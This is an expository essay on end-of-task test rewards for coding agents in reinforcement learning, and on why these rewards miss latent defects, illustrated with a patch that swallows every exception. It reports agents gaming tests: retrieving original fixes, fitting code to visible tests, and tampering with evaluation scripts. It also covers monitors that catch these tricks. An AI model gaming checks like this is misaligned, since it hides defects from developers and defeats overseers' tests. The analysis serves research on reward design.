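# End-of-task rewards for coding agents and the defects they cannot penalize

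## How coding agents are rewarded in training

A coding agent is a large language model that can read and edit the files of a software project and run commands. Given a request, it works until it submits an answer. The model first learns from enormous amounts of text and code, and often from recordings of other models completing programming tasks. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts a programming task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make what it did in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

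The score usually comes from tests, which are small programs that check whether software does what it should, and it arrives as soon as the attempt ends. But people keep using and changing software for years, and a hasty edit may cause no trouble until someone has to build on it. A hasty patch and a careful one earn the same score if both pass the tests. How much this affects the code agents write is an open question, and the answer depends on exactly how the scoring works. The leading laboratories disclose little about their own set-ups, so public knowledge comes mainly from openly published recipes and from what the Qwen Team at Alibaba has described of the pipeline behind its models.

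### One attempt from start to finish

An *episode* is one training attempt at one task. It starts in a container, an isolated, disposable copy of a computer's software and files. The container holds a project's repository (all its code) as it stood before a developer fixed a bug or added a feature. The agent receives a description of the problem, typically an issue that a user filed on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an open coding agent with 32 billion parameters, has four tools for running shell commands, searching the code, viewing and editing files, and declaring the work finished.

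The output of each command goes back to the model, which then picks its next command, often for dozens of rounds. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, formalise this as a decision process in which every step could in principle carry a reward. In practice the reward is zero at every step except the last. For an attempt τ, with action a_t in state z_t at step t, the total therefore reduces to its final term:

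G(τ) = Σ_t R(z_t, a_t) = R(τ)

Here R(τ) is 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 if it does not. A patch is a record of the lines the agent added and removed. The agent's submit command ends the episode and starts the scoring. In *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the system extracts the patch, applies it to the original repository and runs the tests there.

The agent should not be able to read the tests that decide its score, or the fix that a human developer wrote. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent run the project's existing tests, but keeps the additional tests and the grading scripts in a separate evaluator. It also cuts off network access and replaces the project's version history with a single entry, because the history might contain the fix. The evaluator returns an *end-of-task reward*, a single number computed once, when the episode ends.

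The environment is then discarded, so under the standard set-up no episode begins with code that an earlier attempt left behind. Together AI's training run started 512 containers for each model update, covering 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, and all eight attempts at a task began from the same untouched repository. Even in *FC-SWE* (2026), which gives the agent a second try after a failure, the retry by default starts from a clean reset, with a description of the failed attempt added to the prompt.

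### Where the tests come from

Training uses hundreds of thousands of programming tasks, too many to write by hand, so trainers collect them from existing software projects. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) starts from pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a project and that its maintainers review and merge. The team turns these into tasks with the method from *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which has four steps.

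1. A language model splits the merged change into a *fix patch*, which holds the edits to the program itself, and a *test patch*, which holds the tests that the developer added or altered alongside. The pipeline throws out pull requests that contain no tests.
2. The pipeline restores the repository to its state before the fix, and a "building agent" (a second coding agent, whose only job is to prepare tasks) sets up a container and writes a script called the verifier. The script reports only success or failure. It may run the developer's own tests, or, where those are awkward to start, a new test that the building agent writes.
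3. The pipeline runs the verifier twice. It has to fail on the repository with the test patch alone, and pass once the fix patch is in place as well. A script that fails this check goes back to the building agent for another try. On a held-out set of pull requests, this loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.
4. A further language model inspects the script for cheating, such as searching the source files for an expected line of text without ever running the program, and rejects it if it finds any.

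Chen and colleagues narrowed roughly 33 million pull requests to about a million candidates, which yielded 807,693 working tasks from more than 52,000 repositories. They used tasks of this kind to train Qwen3-Max-Thinking, then Alibaba's flagship model.

The check in the third step shows only that the verifier can distinguish the code before the developer's fix from the code after it, not that it can distinguish a good fix from a poor one. The Qwen Team acknowledge both false positives, where a wrong solution passes, and false negatives, where a right one fails. To filter out bad tasks, they built a judge, a language-model agent that checks whether each task's tests match the written request. Measured against human labels, the best version of the judge had an F1 score of about 81% on this question. The F1 score combines the share of its approvals that were right with the share of good tasks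 it found. Some mismatched tasks will therefore get through.

Even with better tests, the reward would not reflect how the agent reached its solution, because it depends only on the final state of the repository. When the Qwen Team added a monitor that reads the log of each attempt and penalises tricks such as looking up the original fix online, the share of attempts that passed with the help of a trick fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, averaged over three benchmarks.

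### Whether the reward covers old behaviour

A change that fixes one thing can break another. Developers guard against this with *regression tests*, which check behaviour that worked before the change and should still work after it. Papers on coding agents call these pass-to-pass tests, and call the tests of the requested change fail-to-pass tests.

Rewards normally depend on both fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Song and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if all of them pass. *SWE-World* (2026) uses the same rule, but its test results are predicted by a language model instead of coming from a real container. Xu and colleagues call requiring every test to pass a standard recipe, and for most issues in their training set, pass-to-pass tests far outnumber fail-to-pass tests.

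Some pipelines test less thoroughly. To save time, Together AI ran only a selected sample of both kinds of test, with a limit of five minutes, compared with thirty in the official evaluation of the benchmark SWE-bench. SWE-Universe accepts a verifier script if it fails before the fix and passes after it. This rule does not require the script to check older behaviour, so whether it does depends on which tests it calls. Regression tests can also detect breakage only in behaviour that someone thought to test.

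A binary reward gives a patch that passes 95 of 100 tests the same score as one that passes 40, though the first is presumably better. Xu and colleagues tried rewarding the fraction of tests passed instead, and training collapsed. Because most of the tests were regression tests, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for making real progress, and 58.3% of the positive reinforcement went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged, so the model was learning to leave the code alone. They then gave more weight to tests that fewer attempts pass. The model trained this way solved 38.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt, against 34.6% with the binary reward. The weighted reward is finer-grained, but it still depends only on test results from within the episode.

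### From a score to a change in the model

A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, because on an easy task nearly every attempt earns it. Training procedures therefore compare attempts at the same task with each other. The most common family of methods goes by the name of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model makes a group of G attempts at one task, and each attempt i receives an *advantage*, which in the simplest version is its reward minus the group's mean reward:

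A_i = R_i − (1/G) Σ_j R_j

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The update makes passing attempts more probable and failing ones less probable in proportion to their advantages, with a cap on how far one update can move the model. If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

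The published recipes vary this formula slightly. The original form of GRPO, which Golubev and colleagues describe, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives rare successes much more weight. In a group of eight attempts, a lone pass gets an advantage of about 2.65 instead of 0.875, while each of four passes gets 1 instead of 0.5. Song and colleagues and Together AI both omit the division, arguing that it biases training according to task difficulty. Both also compare each attempt with the mean of the *other* attempts, which only multiplies every advantage by G/(G − 1), or 8/7 in a group of eight. Group sizes range from four attempts in SWE-Master to ten in the work of Golubev and colleagues.

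The procedure applies a single advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model produced during an attempt. *FC-SWE* gives zero weight to the text that the computer returned. A successful attempt therefore reinforces everything the model did in it, including a pointless detour or a clumsy edit that happened to do no harm. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a reward based only on the outcome offers little direct guidance about the decisions in between. It returns to selected points in an attempt, tries a different action there, and runs the episode to the end again to see whether the final reward changes. This assigns credit to individual actions more precisely, but the credit still depends on the final test result.

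Several recipes also adjust the reward based on the agent's conduct during the episode. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with each step beyond a threshold. Song and colleagues noticed that some agents kept writing and rewriting their own tests until the budget ran out, and that 24.3% of these unfinished attempts had solved the problem, so they score the unfinished work and give half the reward if it passes. *FC-SWE* applies a fixed penalty for malformed commands. None of these adjustments depends on the state of the repository afterwards, except through the test results.

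### Other signals, and why tests win

Tests are one of several sources of reward for coding agents. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorted the reward signals into five types. Execution rewards depend on whether the code compiles and passes its tests. Similarity rewards compare the output with a reference, such as the patch a human developer wrote. Preference rewards come from a model trained to score qualities like usefulness or readability. The other two types have narrower uses. Retrieval rewards suit ranking problems, such as locating the file that contains a bug. Coverage rewards measure how much of a program the tests reach, which suits finding crashes.

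For resolving issues in a repository, the survey recommends execution as the main signal wherever tests exist, because success depends on whether the patch works and running it is the most direct way to find out. Similarity to a reference patch takes little compute to measure (SWE-RL, one system in the survey, trains on it without running any tests), but a patch can closely resemble the reference and still be wrong, and two correct patches may look nothing alike. Learned preference scores can drift as models change, and a model in training may find ways to raise its score without doing better work. Execution also has drawbacks, chiefly that the signal is sparse and that repeatedly running a large project's tests takes a lot of compute. Masud and colleagues accept extra signals, provided that a high score on one of them can never make up for failed tests. Posterior-GRPO, a method they cite,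 gives its preference reward only once the code has passed, and the same approach could be used to rank passing patches by quality.

This is a good reason to use execution to measure whether code works now, but it does not show that working now is enough. The survey lists security, efficiency and readability beside correctness as goals of software, and notes that a program can behave correctly and still be hard to understand.

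### A patch that passes and costs more later

Tests can miss defects, as an invented example shows. A shop imports the day's orders from a file every night, and the import crashes whenever a row contains a malformed date. According to the issue, one bad row should not stop the rest from being imported. The hidden tests run the import on a file with one malformed date and check that it finishes with all the other orders in place. The regression tests check that clean files import as before.

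One attempt catches the date error specifically, skips the row and writes it to a log so that someone can correct it. Another attempt does this:

```
for row in rows:
    try:
        save(parse(row))
    except Exception:
        pass
```

An exception is the signal a program raises when something goes wrong. The last two lines catch every exception and discard it, which programmers call swallowing the exception. Both patches pass all the tests. If the other six attempts in the group fail, each patch gets an advantage of +0.75, and the update reinforces them equally.

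Weeks later, the database refuses connections for ten minutes in the middle of the import. With the first patch, the import stops with an error, and someone runs it again. With the second, it drops every order it processes during those ten minutes and finishes without reporting an error.

The second patch is a *shortcut*, a way of passing the end-of-task check that saves effort now but raises the expected cost of later work. The effort saved was working out which errors can occur and what should happen for each. The patch also contains a *latent defect*, a fault that is in the code when the task ends but that people discover only later. *Latent debt* is the wider term for the total later cost of a patch, from both latent defects and code that is harder to change. In the shop's case, it includes the search for the missing orders and the repair. It also includes the afternoon the next developer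 spends finding out what errors those two lines have been hiding, which would be lost even if the database never failed.

The word "expected" matters in the first definition because the same lines would do no harm in a script that someone runs once and deletes. A shortcut in this sense also need not involve cheating. The Qwen Team use "shortcut" for looking up the original fix or tampering with the tests. A monitor built to catch those would not flag the shop's import, because the agent read the code, edited it and ran the tests as any developer might. A test that simulated a failing database would have caught the fault. But the pipeline's tests come from the developer who wrote the original fix, and that developer had little reason to write such a test because their own code never swallowed the exception.

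## Why the reward misses later costs

The two patches to the shop's import earned the same reward, although one of them would later lose the shop's orders. Some notation shows where the reward calculation omits that loss, and when training merely fails to discourage shortcuts rather than making them more common.

### Two returns

Reinforcement learning tries to raise an agent's average *return*, its total reward over an episode. For a coding agent this is just the end-of-task reward:

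G_train(τ) = R(τ)

The owner of the project also has to pay the patch's latent debt. Write s_T for the repository as the episode leaves it, and C_1, C_2, … for the separate costs that make up the debt. The owner would want training to raise

G_intended(τ) = R(τ) − E[C_1 + C_2 + … | s_T]

where E[… | s_T] is the average over everything that might happen to a repository in that state. Costs are in units of reward, so a cost of 0.5 cancels half the value of passing. Some can be negative, because a patch that untangles a confusing function makes later work cheaper. The second term, taken with its minus sign, is the *terminal value* of the repository, V(s_T), so the two returns differ by exactly that amount:

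G_intended(τ) = G_train(τ) + V(s_T)

Training on G_train is therefore equivalent to training on G_intended with V(s_T) set to zero for every final repository. Any other constant would have the same effect, because the advantage subtracts the group's mean reward and the constant cancels. The error arises when two attempts at the same task lead to different later costs but receive the same terminal value. Even a neglected codebase causes no error if it is equally hard to maintain after every attempt.

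### The end of the episode and the end of the project

Researchers who train simulated robots have faced a simpler form of this problem. In a benchmark called Hopper, a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. An episode can end because the robot falls, after which it can earn nothing more, or because time runs out while it is still hopping. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for such environments, calls the fall a termination and the timeout a truncation.

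Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens when training treats both alike. By convention, an ending is a move into an absorbing state, which the robot never leaves and which pays zero reward for ever. That is right for a fall. For a timeout, it discards everything the robot would have earned had the episode continued. If the real task has no time limit, the value of a state s at time t should include the value of the state S_T in which the clock stops:

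v(s) = E[G_{t:T} + γ^(T−t) v(S_T)]

Here G_{t:T} is the reward collected before the time limit T, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 1, as in the coding recipes that add up rewards, this expression has the same form as the intended return, which is the reward up to the cutoff plus a terminal value.

The robot was first trained to do well over 300 steps, with the remaining time as an input. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the simulation had continued. Pardo and colleagues then trained it for the unlimited task by adding an estimate of v(S_T) whenever an episode reached its time limit. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, the robot could hop for at least a million steps.

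For the repository, a coding agent's submit command is a truncation, although it looks like a termination because the agent has finished its task. People will go on running and changing the code, and the episode stops there only because the trainers need a score. Setting the terminal value to zero is correct only for a throwaway script.

Adding the final state's value, as in the robot example, does not transfer directly to coding agents. A hopping robot passes through similar positions early and late in its episodes, so the training data show what follows from them. A coding episode starts from code that human developers wrote, and the trainers discard the agent's finished code, so the data contain no example of what follows from s_T. Pardo and colleagues point out that adding the final state's value works only if that value is predicted reliably, and they recommend varying the starting states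 so that the agent sees enough of the environment. GRPO also keeps no running estimate of state values, so anyone who wants to include V(s_T) has to measure or estimate it separately and add it to the reward.

### Sixteen attempts at one task

*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xiaomi trains its MiMo models on code, using groups of 16 attempts and the simplest version of the advantage. Suppose six attempts in a group pass with careful work, four pass by a shortcut and six fail. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the mean reward is 10/16 = 0.625. If 0.5 were subtracted for each passing shortcut to account for the problems it causes later, the total reward would fall from 10 to 8 and the mean to 0.5.

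| Outcome | Attempts | Reward | Advantage | Reward after the charge | Advantage after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, careful | 6 | 1 | +0.375 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Passes, shortcut | 4 | 1 | +0.375 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fails | 6 | 0 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.5 |

Without the charge, the update reinforces careful passes and shortcuts equally, but with it, only careful passes are reinforced. For a general charge c, the shortcut's advantage is 0.375 − 0.75c, so a charge above 0.5 would make the model less likely to repeat code that passed every test. This is desirable if c reflects real costs, because the patch was then not worth having, but if somebody has mislabelled a sound patch, training discourages good work.

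The penalty also raises the advantage of each failed attempt from −0.625 to −0.5, although those attempts have not changed. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so lowering one attempt's reward raises the advantage of every other attempt. Dong and colleagues point out that discounting rewards directly has the same side effect, and they designed their method to avoid it.

When every attempt in a group passes, the model learns nothing from the standard reward, and Dong and colleagues drop such groups from training. But on tasks a model has mastered, code quality is the main thing left to learn. If 12 of 16 passing attempts were careful and 4 were shortcuts, the same 0.5 penalty on shortcuts would give the careful attempts +0.125 and the shortcuts −0.375 relative to the group average.

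### Indifference

The table doesn't show which approach the six failed attempts took. Suppose all six were careful. Then 6 of the 12 careful attempts passed, as did all 4 shortcuts. The advantages of the careful attempts sum to 6 × 0.375 − 6 × 0.625 = −1.5, and those of the shortcuts sum to 4 × 0.375 = +1.5. The update therefore shifts the model towards shortcuts, even though every pass received the same advantage. If the failures had been split between the two approaches in the same proportion as the passes, both sums would be zero.

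The effect of omitting a terminal value, which would account for costs after the task ends, depends on pass rates. If shortcuts and careful work pass equally often, the reward favors neither. If shortcuts pass more often, training selects for them.

Training can change the ratio of two behaviours even when they earn equal reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised model that has several fixed behaviours and learns only how often to use each. Under natural gradient ascent, two behaviours with equal rewards keep their original ratio. Under ordinary gradient ascent, if two behaviours tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start increases its lead.

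Real training also works from random samples, so chance alone can change the mixture. An appendix to *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that when there are several equally good options and one bad one, GRPO and the older method REINFORCE collapse onto a single option. A penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this, and if training settles down, the good options keep the proportions they began with. These results are for toy problems, but Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that many of the algorithms now in use also reduce the diversity of a model's attempts as training proceeds.

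If the reward is the same for careful and sloppy work, a model that starts out mostly careful may well become more careful, and one that starts out sloppy may become sloppier. These habits come from earlier stages of training, and the reward does not correct them.

### Selection

Now suppose shortcuts pass 60% of the time and careful work passes 50%. In the exponential-weights model, each way of working has a share of the attempts. After every step, the model multiplies each share by e^(η × pass rate), where η is a step size, and rescales the shares to add up to one. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) gives this rule, with a step size of 1, as the standard step-by-step form of the replicator equation, which describes competing types in a population in evolutionary game theory. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) notes that the natural gradient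 also produces this rule for a simple policy.

The rescaling cancels if one follows the odds, the share of shortcuts divided by the share of careful work:

odds after t steps = starting odds × e^(η t (p_s − p_c))

Here p_s and p_c are the pass rates of shortcuts and careful work. If shortcuts begin at 10% of attempts, their starting odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. With η = 1 and p_s − p_c = 0.1, twenty steps multiply the odds by e² ≈ 7.4, to 0.82, or about 45% of attempts. Shortcuts reach half of attempts at step 22 and 86% by step 40.

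One step in this model does not correspond to one update in a real training run, so the speed means little. Under ordinary gradient ascent, which reinforces a rare behaviour more slowly, the same climb takes roughly three times as long. The direction and the compounding do carry over to real training. A ten-point gap in pass rates that nobody would notice in a single group of 16 attempts is enough to change how the agent usually works. This model also holds both pass rates fixed, while in a real run the agent's careful work improves too. If careful work caught up at 60%, selection would stop and the mixture would stay as it was at that point.

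This kind of selection takes no account of how a behaviour performs outside training. Barzdukas and colleagues show this with a deliberately artificial experiment. They trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when a question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The model initially played each about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, using only questions labelled A, and the model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the questions under the two labels were identical. Later maintenance is like label B because nothing that happens there affects which behaviour training selects. The analogy exaggerates the danger, because Bob earned nothing on A, whereas careful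 coding usually earns reward when it is done well.

There are reasons to expect some shortcuts to pass more often than careful work. Suppose the malformed row in the shop's hidden test has an empty date, which raises a different error from the one the careful agent anticipated. The narrow patch crashes and fails the test, while the patch that swallows every exception passes. Shortcuts that save effort can also pass more often when attempts have a length limit. In the training run that Dong and colleagues used as their baseline, attempts at a benchmark of long tasks grew to an average of 132 turns, and more of them hit the limit as the pass rate fell. A quicker method would reach the limit less often. A penalty per step, like the one Golubev and colleagues subtract, favours the quicker method even when pass rates are equal.

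Other shortcuts lower the odds of passing. A hasty edit, for example, can break old behaviour that the regression tests cover. The best direct figures concern cheating. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reported an overall pass rate of 60.0% and compared it with the rates for attempts that showed particular behaviours. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 51.6% for those that fitted their code to the visible tests and 41.5% for those that tampered with the evaluation scripts. A reward based on passing would therefore favour the first behaviour and suppress the other two. The comparison is loose, though, because an agent may tamper with the scripts mainly when it is already stuck on a hard task. These sources give no such figures for ordinary shortcuts like the swallowed exception, and whether training has made coding agents write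 worse code is a separate empirical question.

### How large a charge has to be

A charge for later costs works against selection only if it is large enough and lands often enough. Let c be the charge on a shortcut that has passed, and q the probability that someone or something detects the shortcut in time to apply it. A shortcut then earns p_s(1 − qc) on average and careful work still earns p_c. Careful work comes out ahead when

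p_s × q × c > p_s − p_c

With the pass rates above, this condition becomes 0.6qc > 0.1, or qc > 1/6. A charge of 0.5 reverses selection if it reaches more than a third of the passing shortcuts. A charge of 1, which removes the whole reward, does so if it reaches more than a sixth. The same reasoning fits the group of 16 when all six failures were careful attempts. Shortcuts then pass every time and careful attempts half the time, so the break-even is qc = 0.5, and a charge of 0.5 on every shortcut makes the advantages for each way of working sum to zero.

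The condition is equivalent to qc > 1 − p_c/p_s, so the break-even point depends on the ratio of the pass rate for careful work, p_c, to the pass rate for shortcuts, p_s. If shortcuts passed 90% of the time and careful work 50%, qc would have to exceed 0.44. The penalty therefore has to be largest on hard tasks, where careful work fails most often.

False alarms make this condition harder to meet. If the detector also penalizes careful passes with probability f, the condition becomes 0.6qc − 0.5fc > 0.1. With c = 0.5 and q = 0.5, a false-alarm rate of 10% leaves 0.125 on the left, which is enough. A rate of 25% leaves 0.0875, so training favours shortcuts again, even though the detector is twice as likely to flag a shortcut as careful work.

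Under the standard reward, q is zero for a cost that appears after the episode, because the *reward window*, the period after an action in which its consequences can still change the reward, has ended. No value of c makes up for a q of zero.

### What could have been known at the time

Later costs differ in how foreseeable they were when the task ended, and the shop's second patch includes every kind.

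The behaviour that drops orders was in the code from the start, and a test that simulated a failing database would have exposed it within seconds. Defects like this are *checkable at the end but unchecked*. The reward misses them because the tests don't cover them, and better tests would let R penalize them without a longer window.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such costs may be a large part of the total. In the study, agents made three real changes in sequence to the same project, and the later changes were attempted on both the agent's own earlier code and the developers' code. In 68% of the later tasks, the agent's own code already failed tests belonging to earlier changes. Where it passed them, agents did about as well on it as on the developers' code. One agent had to make a scheduling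 library work under Python 3. It converted only the calls that the task exercised, while the developer had fixed the whole module. The agent then failed the next task on its own version, though it had solved the same task on the developer's. Running more of the module would have exposed the unconverted calls. A reward that ran the tests for the earlier changes would give zero for most of these failures, so they are evidence of unreliable agents more than of a problem with giving the reward at the end of the task. The comparison covers only the next two changes, in projects with a median of 1,744 lines.

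No test detects the afternoon that the next developer will spend working out what the swallowed exceptions were hiding, but an experienced reviewer could foresee it, so it is *predictable only by judgement*. Redundant fallback logic, patches that treat a symptom and new mechanisms that duplicate existing ones also belong in this category. The grader that Dong and colleagues built is meant to mark them down. Simple measurements are a poor substitute for the reviewer. Pan and colleagues took code that passed all earlier tests and measured six properties of the agent's change, including its excess length, its complexity and how many other parts of the program it affected. None was reliably associated with trouble on the next task, though they had only 36 cases of such trouble.

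The harm from the swallowed exception depends on whether the database ever fails during an import, so inspecting the patch at the time cannot determine it. At best, one can estimate the expected loss by multiplying the probability of a failure by the size of the loss. If there is a 5% chance of a failure during the import within the month, and the loss would be worth 4 units of reward, the expected loss is 0.2. With the earlier pass rates of 60% and 50%, deducting the full loss whenever it occurred would be just enough to reverse selection, since 0.2 is more than 1/6. But 19 out of 20 such patches would go through the month without a deduction, and training would reinforce each of them as if it were sound.

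An end-of-task reward also cannot account for the next request. In the same analysis, Pan and colleagues found one property of earlier changes that did matter: whether they touched functions that the next task would need to modify. An increase of one standard deviation in this overlap was associated with 14% fewer tokens and with 2.2 times the odds that the agent solved a task on its own code that it had failed on the developers' code. The overlap cannot be computed in advance because it depends on what the next task is.

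Some defects add work to later tasks without causing them to fail. Many projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, with details such as the command that runs the tests. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines what agents do when a line in such a file is out of date. Agents followed an outdated test command almost every time and an outdated procedure in about two-thirds of runs, but were never misled by an outdated code location. The outdated lines caused extra work each time an agent encountered them, but this did not show up in success rates. Even a reward that covered later tasks would miss the extra work if it recorded only whether those tasks passed.

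### Do long episodes solve the problem?

Coding episodes now often run to more than a hundred turns. An agent that writes a tangled function at turn 20 has to work with it at turn 90, and if the function causes the agent to fail, the reward falls. One view is that agents therefore already face some of the consequences of their own code, and that longer episodes would expose them to the remaining ones.

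An end-of-task reward can reflect later costs that arrive before the episode ends. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which tests agents on a long series of changes to one codebase, reports more rework and error recovery as technical debt builds up. Suppose an episode contains n changes of equal size, and the cost of a poor change falls on the change L places later. Then n − L of the n changes have their costs inside the episode. That is 19 of 20 changes when the cost falls on the next change, and 5 of 10 when it falls five changes later. A fault that surfaces only when real users arrive stays outside the episode, no matter how many changes the episode contains.

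The reward never covers the later effects of the agent's last changes, and the agent is in a good position to know which changes those are. Pardo and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a two-state game. At each step, the player can stay put for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every step afterwards. With a fixed time limit, the best strategy is to wait until the final step and then jump, and a longer limit only postpones the jump. The player needs to be told how much time remains, but a coding agent doesn't, because it ends the episode itself by submitting.

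The reward also barely reflects extra effort within the episode. If a messy function doubles the work on a later step but the tests still pass, the reward is still 1, unless the training recipe penalises length or the attempt runs out of budget. An agent that returns to its own function usually has its earlier work and intentions in context. In *SWE-Milestone*, agents reused what they had already learned about the project, and at one stage their median effort fell to about 0.83 times what independent tasks required. The next developer lacks that context, so Pan and colleagues started every task in a fresh session, with only the repository carried over. Code that is clear only to someone who remembers writing it would do worse in their setup than in one long episode.

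Finally, even when an action causes problems within the episode, training may not penalize that action, because all the actions in an attempt share one advantage. *SWE-MILE* (2026) notes this difficulty for long tasks in particular. If an early shortcut leads to forty turns of repair and the repaired code passes, the update reinforces the shortcut along with the repair.

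## What happens when later work builds on agent code

Most benchmarks for coding agents start every task from code that people wrote, as training episodes do, so their results cannot show whether an agent's code is harder to build on. In 2026, two groups tested this by setting agents the same *follow-up task* twice, once on an agent's earlier work and once on the developers'. They needed the comparison because an agent that fails on agent code might have failed on anyone's code. Both groups found that agents succeed about five percentage points less often on agent code. They disagree about whether this still holds when the agent's code passes its tests, the case that matters most for a reward based on tests.

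### The same task on two versions of the code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, turned existing benchmark tasks into pairs with a method they call CodeThread. The method deletes the bodies of the functions a task targets, leaving their names and parameters, and a model rewrites them from a description. The rewritten code is used only if it passes all the regression tests and still fails the tests for the issue, so it has restored the old behaviour without fixing the issue by accident. The same model then tries to fix the issue twice, once on its own version of the functions and once on the developers' version.

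The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. The 1,377 candidate tasks came from four benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Multilingual contain bug fixes, FeatBench contains new features, and SWE-Bench Pro contains larger changes that often span several files.

The paper's abstract reports that the resolve rate, the share of issues fixed, drops by "up to 13.1%" on agent code, meaning percentage points. GLM 4.7 fixed 45.2% of the SWE-Bench Pro issues on human code and 32.0% on its own, which is 29% fewer successes. This is the largest drop among 16 combinations of model and benchmark, measured on the tasks that all four models had in common. When each model's full set of usable tasks is counted, GLM's drop on SWE-Bench Pro shrinks to 11.1 points, and the largest drop is 13.8 points, for GLM on 58 tasks from SWE-Bench Multilingual. At the other extreme, Claude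 did 6.2 points better on agent code in FeatBench, but that comparison had 16 tasks, so the difference is a single task.

The published counts for all 16 combinations add up to roughly 2,500 pairs of attempts. Agents fixed about 53% of the issues on human code and 48% on agent code. In 64.3% of the 454 pairs where the outcomes differed, the agent succeeded only on the human version; in the rest, it succeeded only on the agent version. A split this uneven would almost never arise by chance, even allowing for the same tasks recurring across models. Each attempt ran once, so luck explains some of the disagreement in both directions.

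The gap was about 3 points on SWE-Bench Verified and between 6 and 7 on SWE-Bench Pro and FeatBench. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) had the largest average drop, 8.2 points, compared with 4.1 for bug fixes.

To see what distinguished the pairs, Patel and colleagues took the 405 with complete data and estimated how various features changed the odds that only the human version led to success. Four of the features were standard measurements of code:

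- cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function
- cognitive complexity, which adds a penalty for nesting
- Halstead volume, based on counts of operators and operands
- the number of logical lines

Differences in these measurements between the agent's functions and the developers' had almost no estimated effect on the odds, but the uncertainty is wide enough that a moderate effect is possible.

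A change in how the functions treated bad input or errors did matter, multiplying the odds that only the human version led to success by 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). Another language model, acting as judge, identified these changes by comparing the two versions. Typical examples are an added check that rejects some inputs and a default value that silently replaces a missing one where the developers' code would have raised an error. The judge's instructions also mention swallowed exceptions, like the one in the shop's import. A human auditor checked 50 of the judge's labels for whether the change was of this kind and agreed with 48.

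This accounts for only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues had the judge examine 262 cases where only the human version led to success and the agent's functions had diverged from it. The judge traced the failed test to the divergence in 54 cases (20.6%) and found the failure unrelated in 195. It also found that the agent, while working on the issue, left the divergence untouched in 85.9% of cases.

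Those 54 cases look like latent defects, because the code passed every regression test and caused a failure only when someone extended it. But some may not be defects. The developers' tests for the issue may require the exact error that the developers' version raises. A function that raises a different but equally sensible error would fail those tests, and the experiment would count it along with the real faults.

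### Failures that carry forward

Pan and colleagues reached a similar overall figure by letting the agents' mistakes carry over into later changes. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes, drawn from 50 Python projects. Before accepting a sequence, they applied the developers' own changes in order and checked that all the tests so far passed after each one, leaving out the few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. If a test from an earlier change fails during the experiment, the agent's code must therefore be the cause. Five coding systems, each running on GPT-5.6-Luna and on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 paired attempts at the second and third changes.

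Agents' solve rate on these tasks was 5.6 points lower when they built on their own earlier code than on the developers' (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and it was lower in all ten combinations of system and model. On the first task in each sequence, both runs start from identical code, so any difference is due to chance. The runs that went on to use the agents' own code did 1.8 points better on that task. The gap widened from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

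A maintainer would also want earlier changes to keep working. When Pan and colleagues also required the tests from those changes to pass, the success rate was 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own. They then split the pairs by whether the agent's code was already failing earlier tests when the new task began.

| Agent's code at the start | Pairs | New and earlier tests pass, starting from developers' code | New and earlier tests pass, starting from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
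|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

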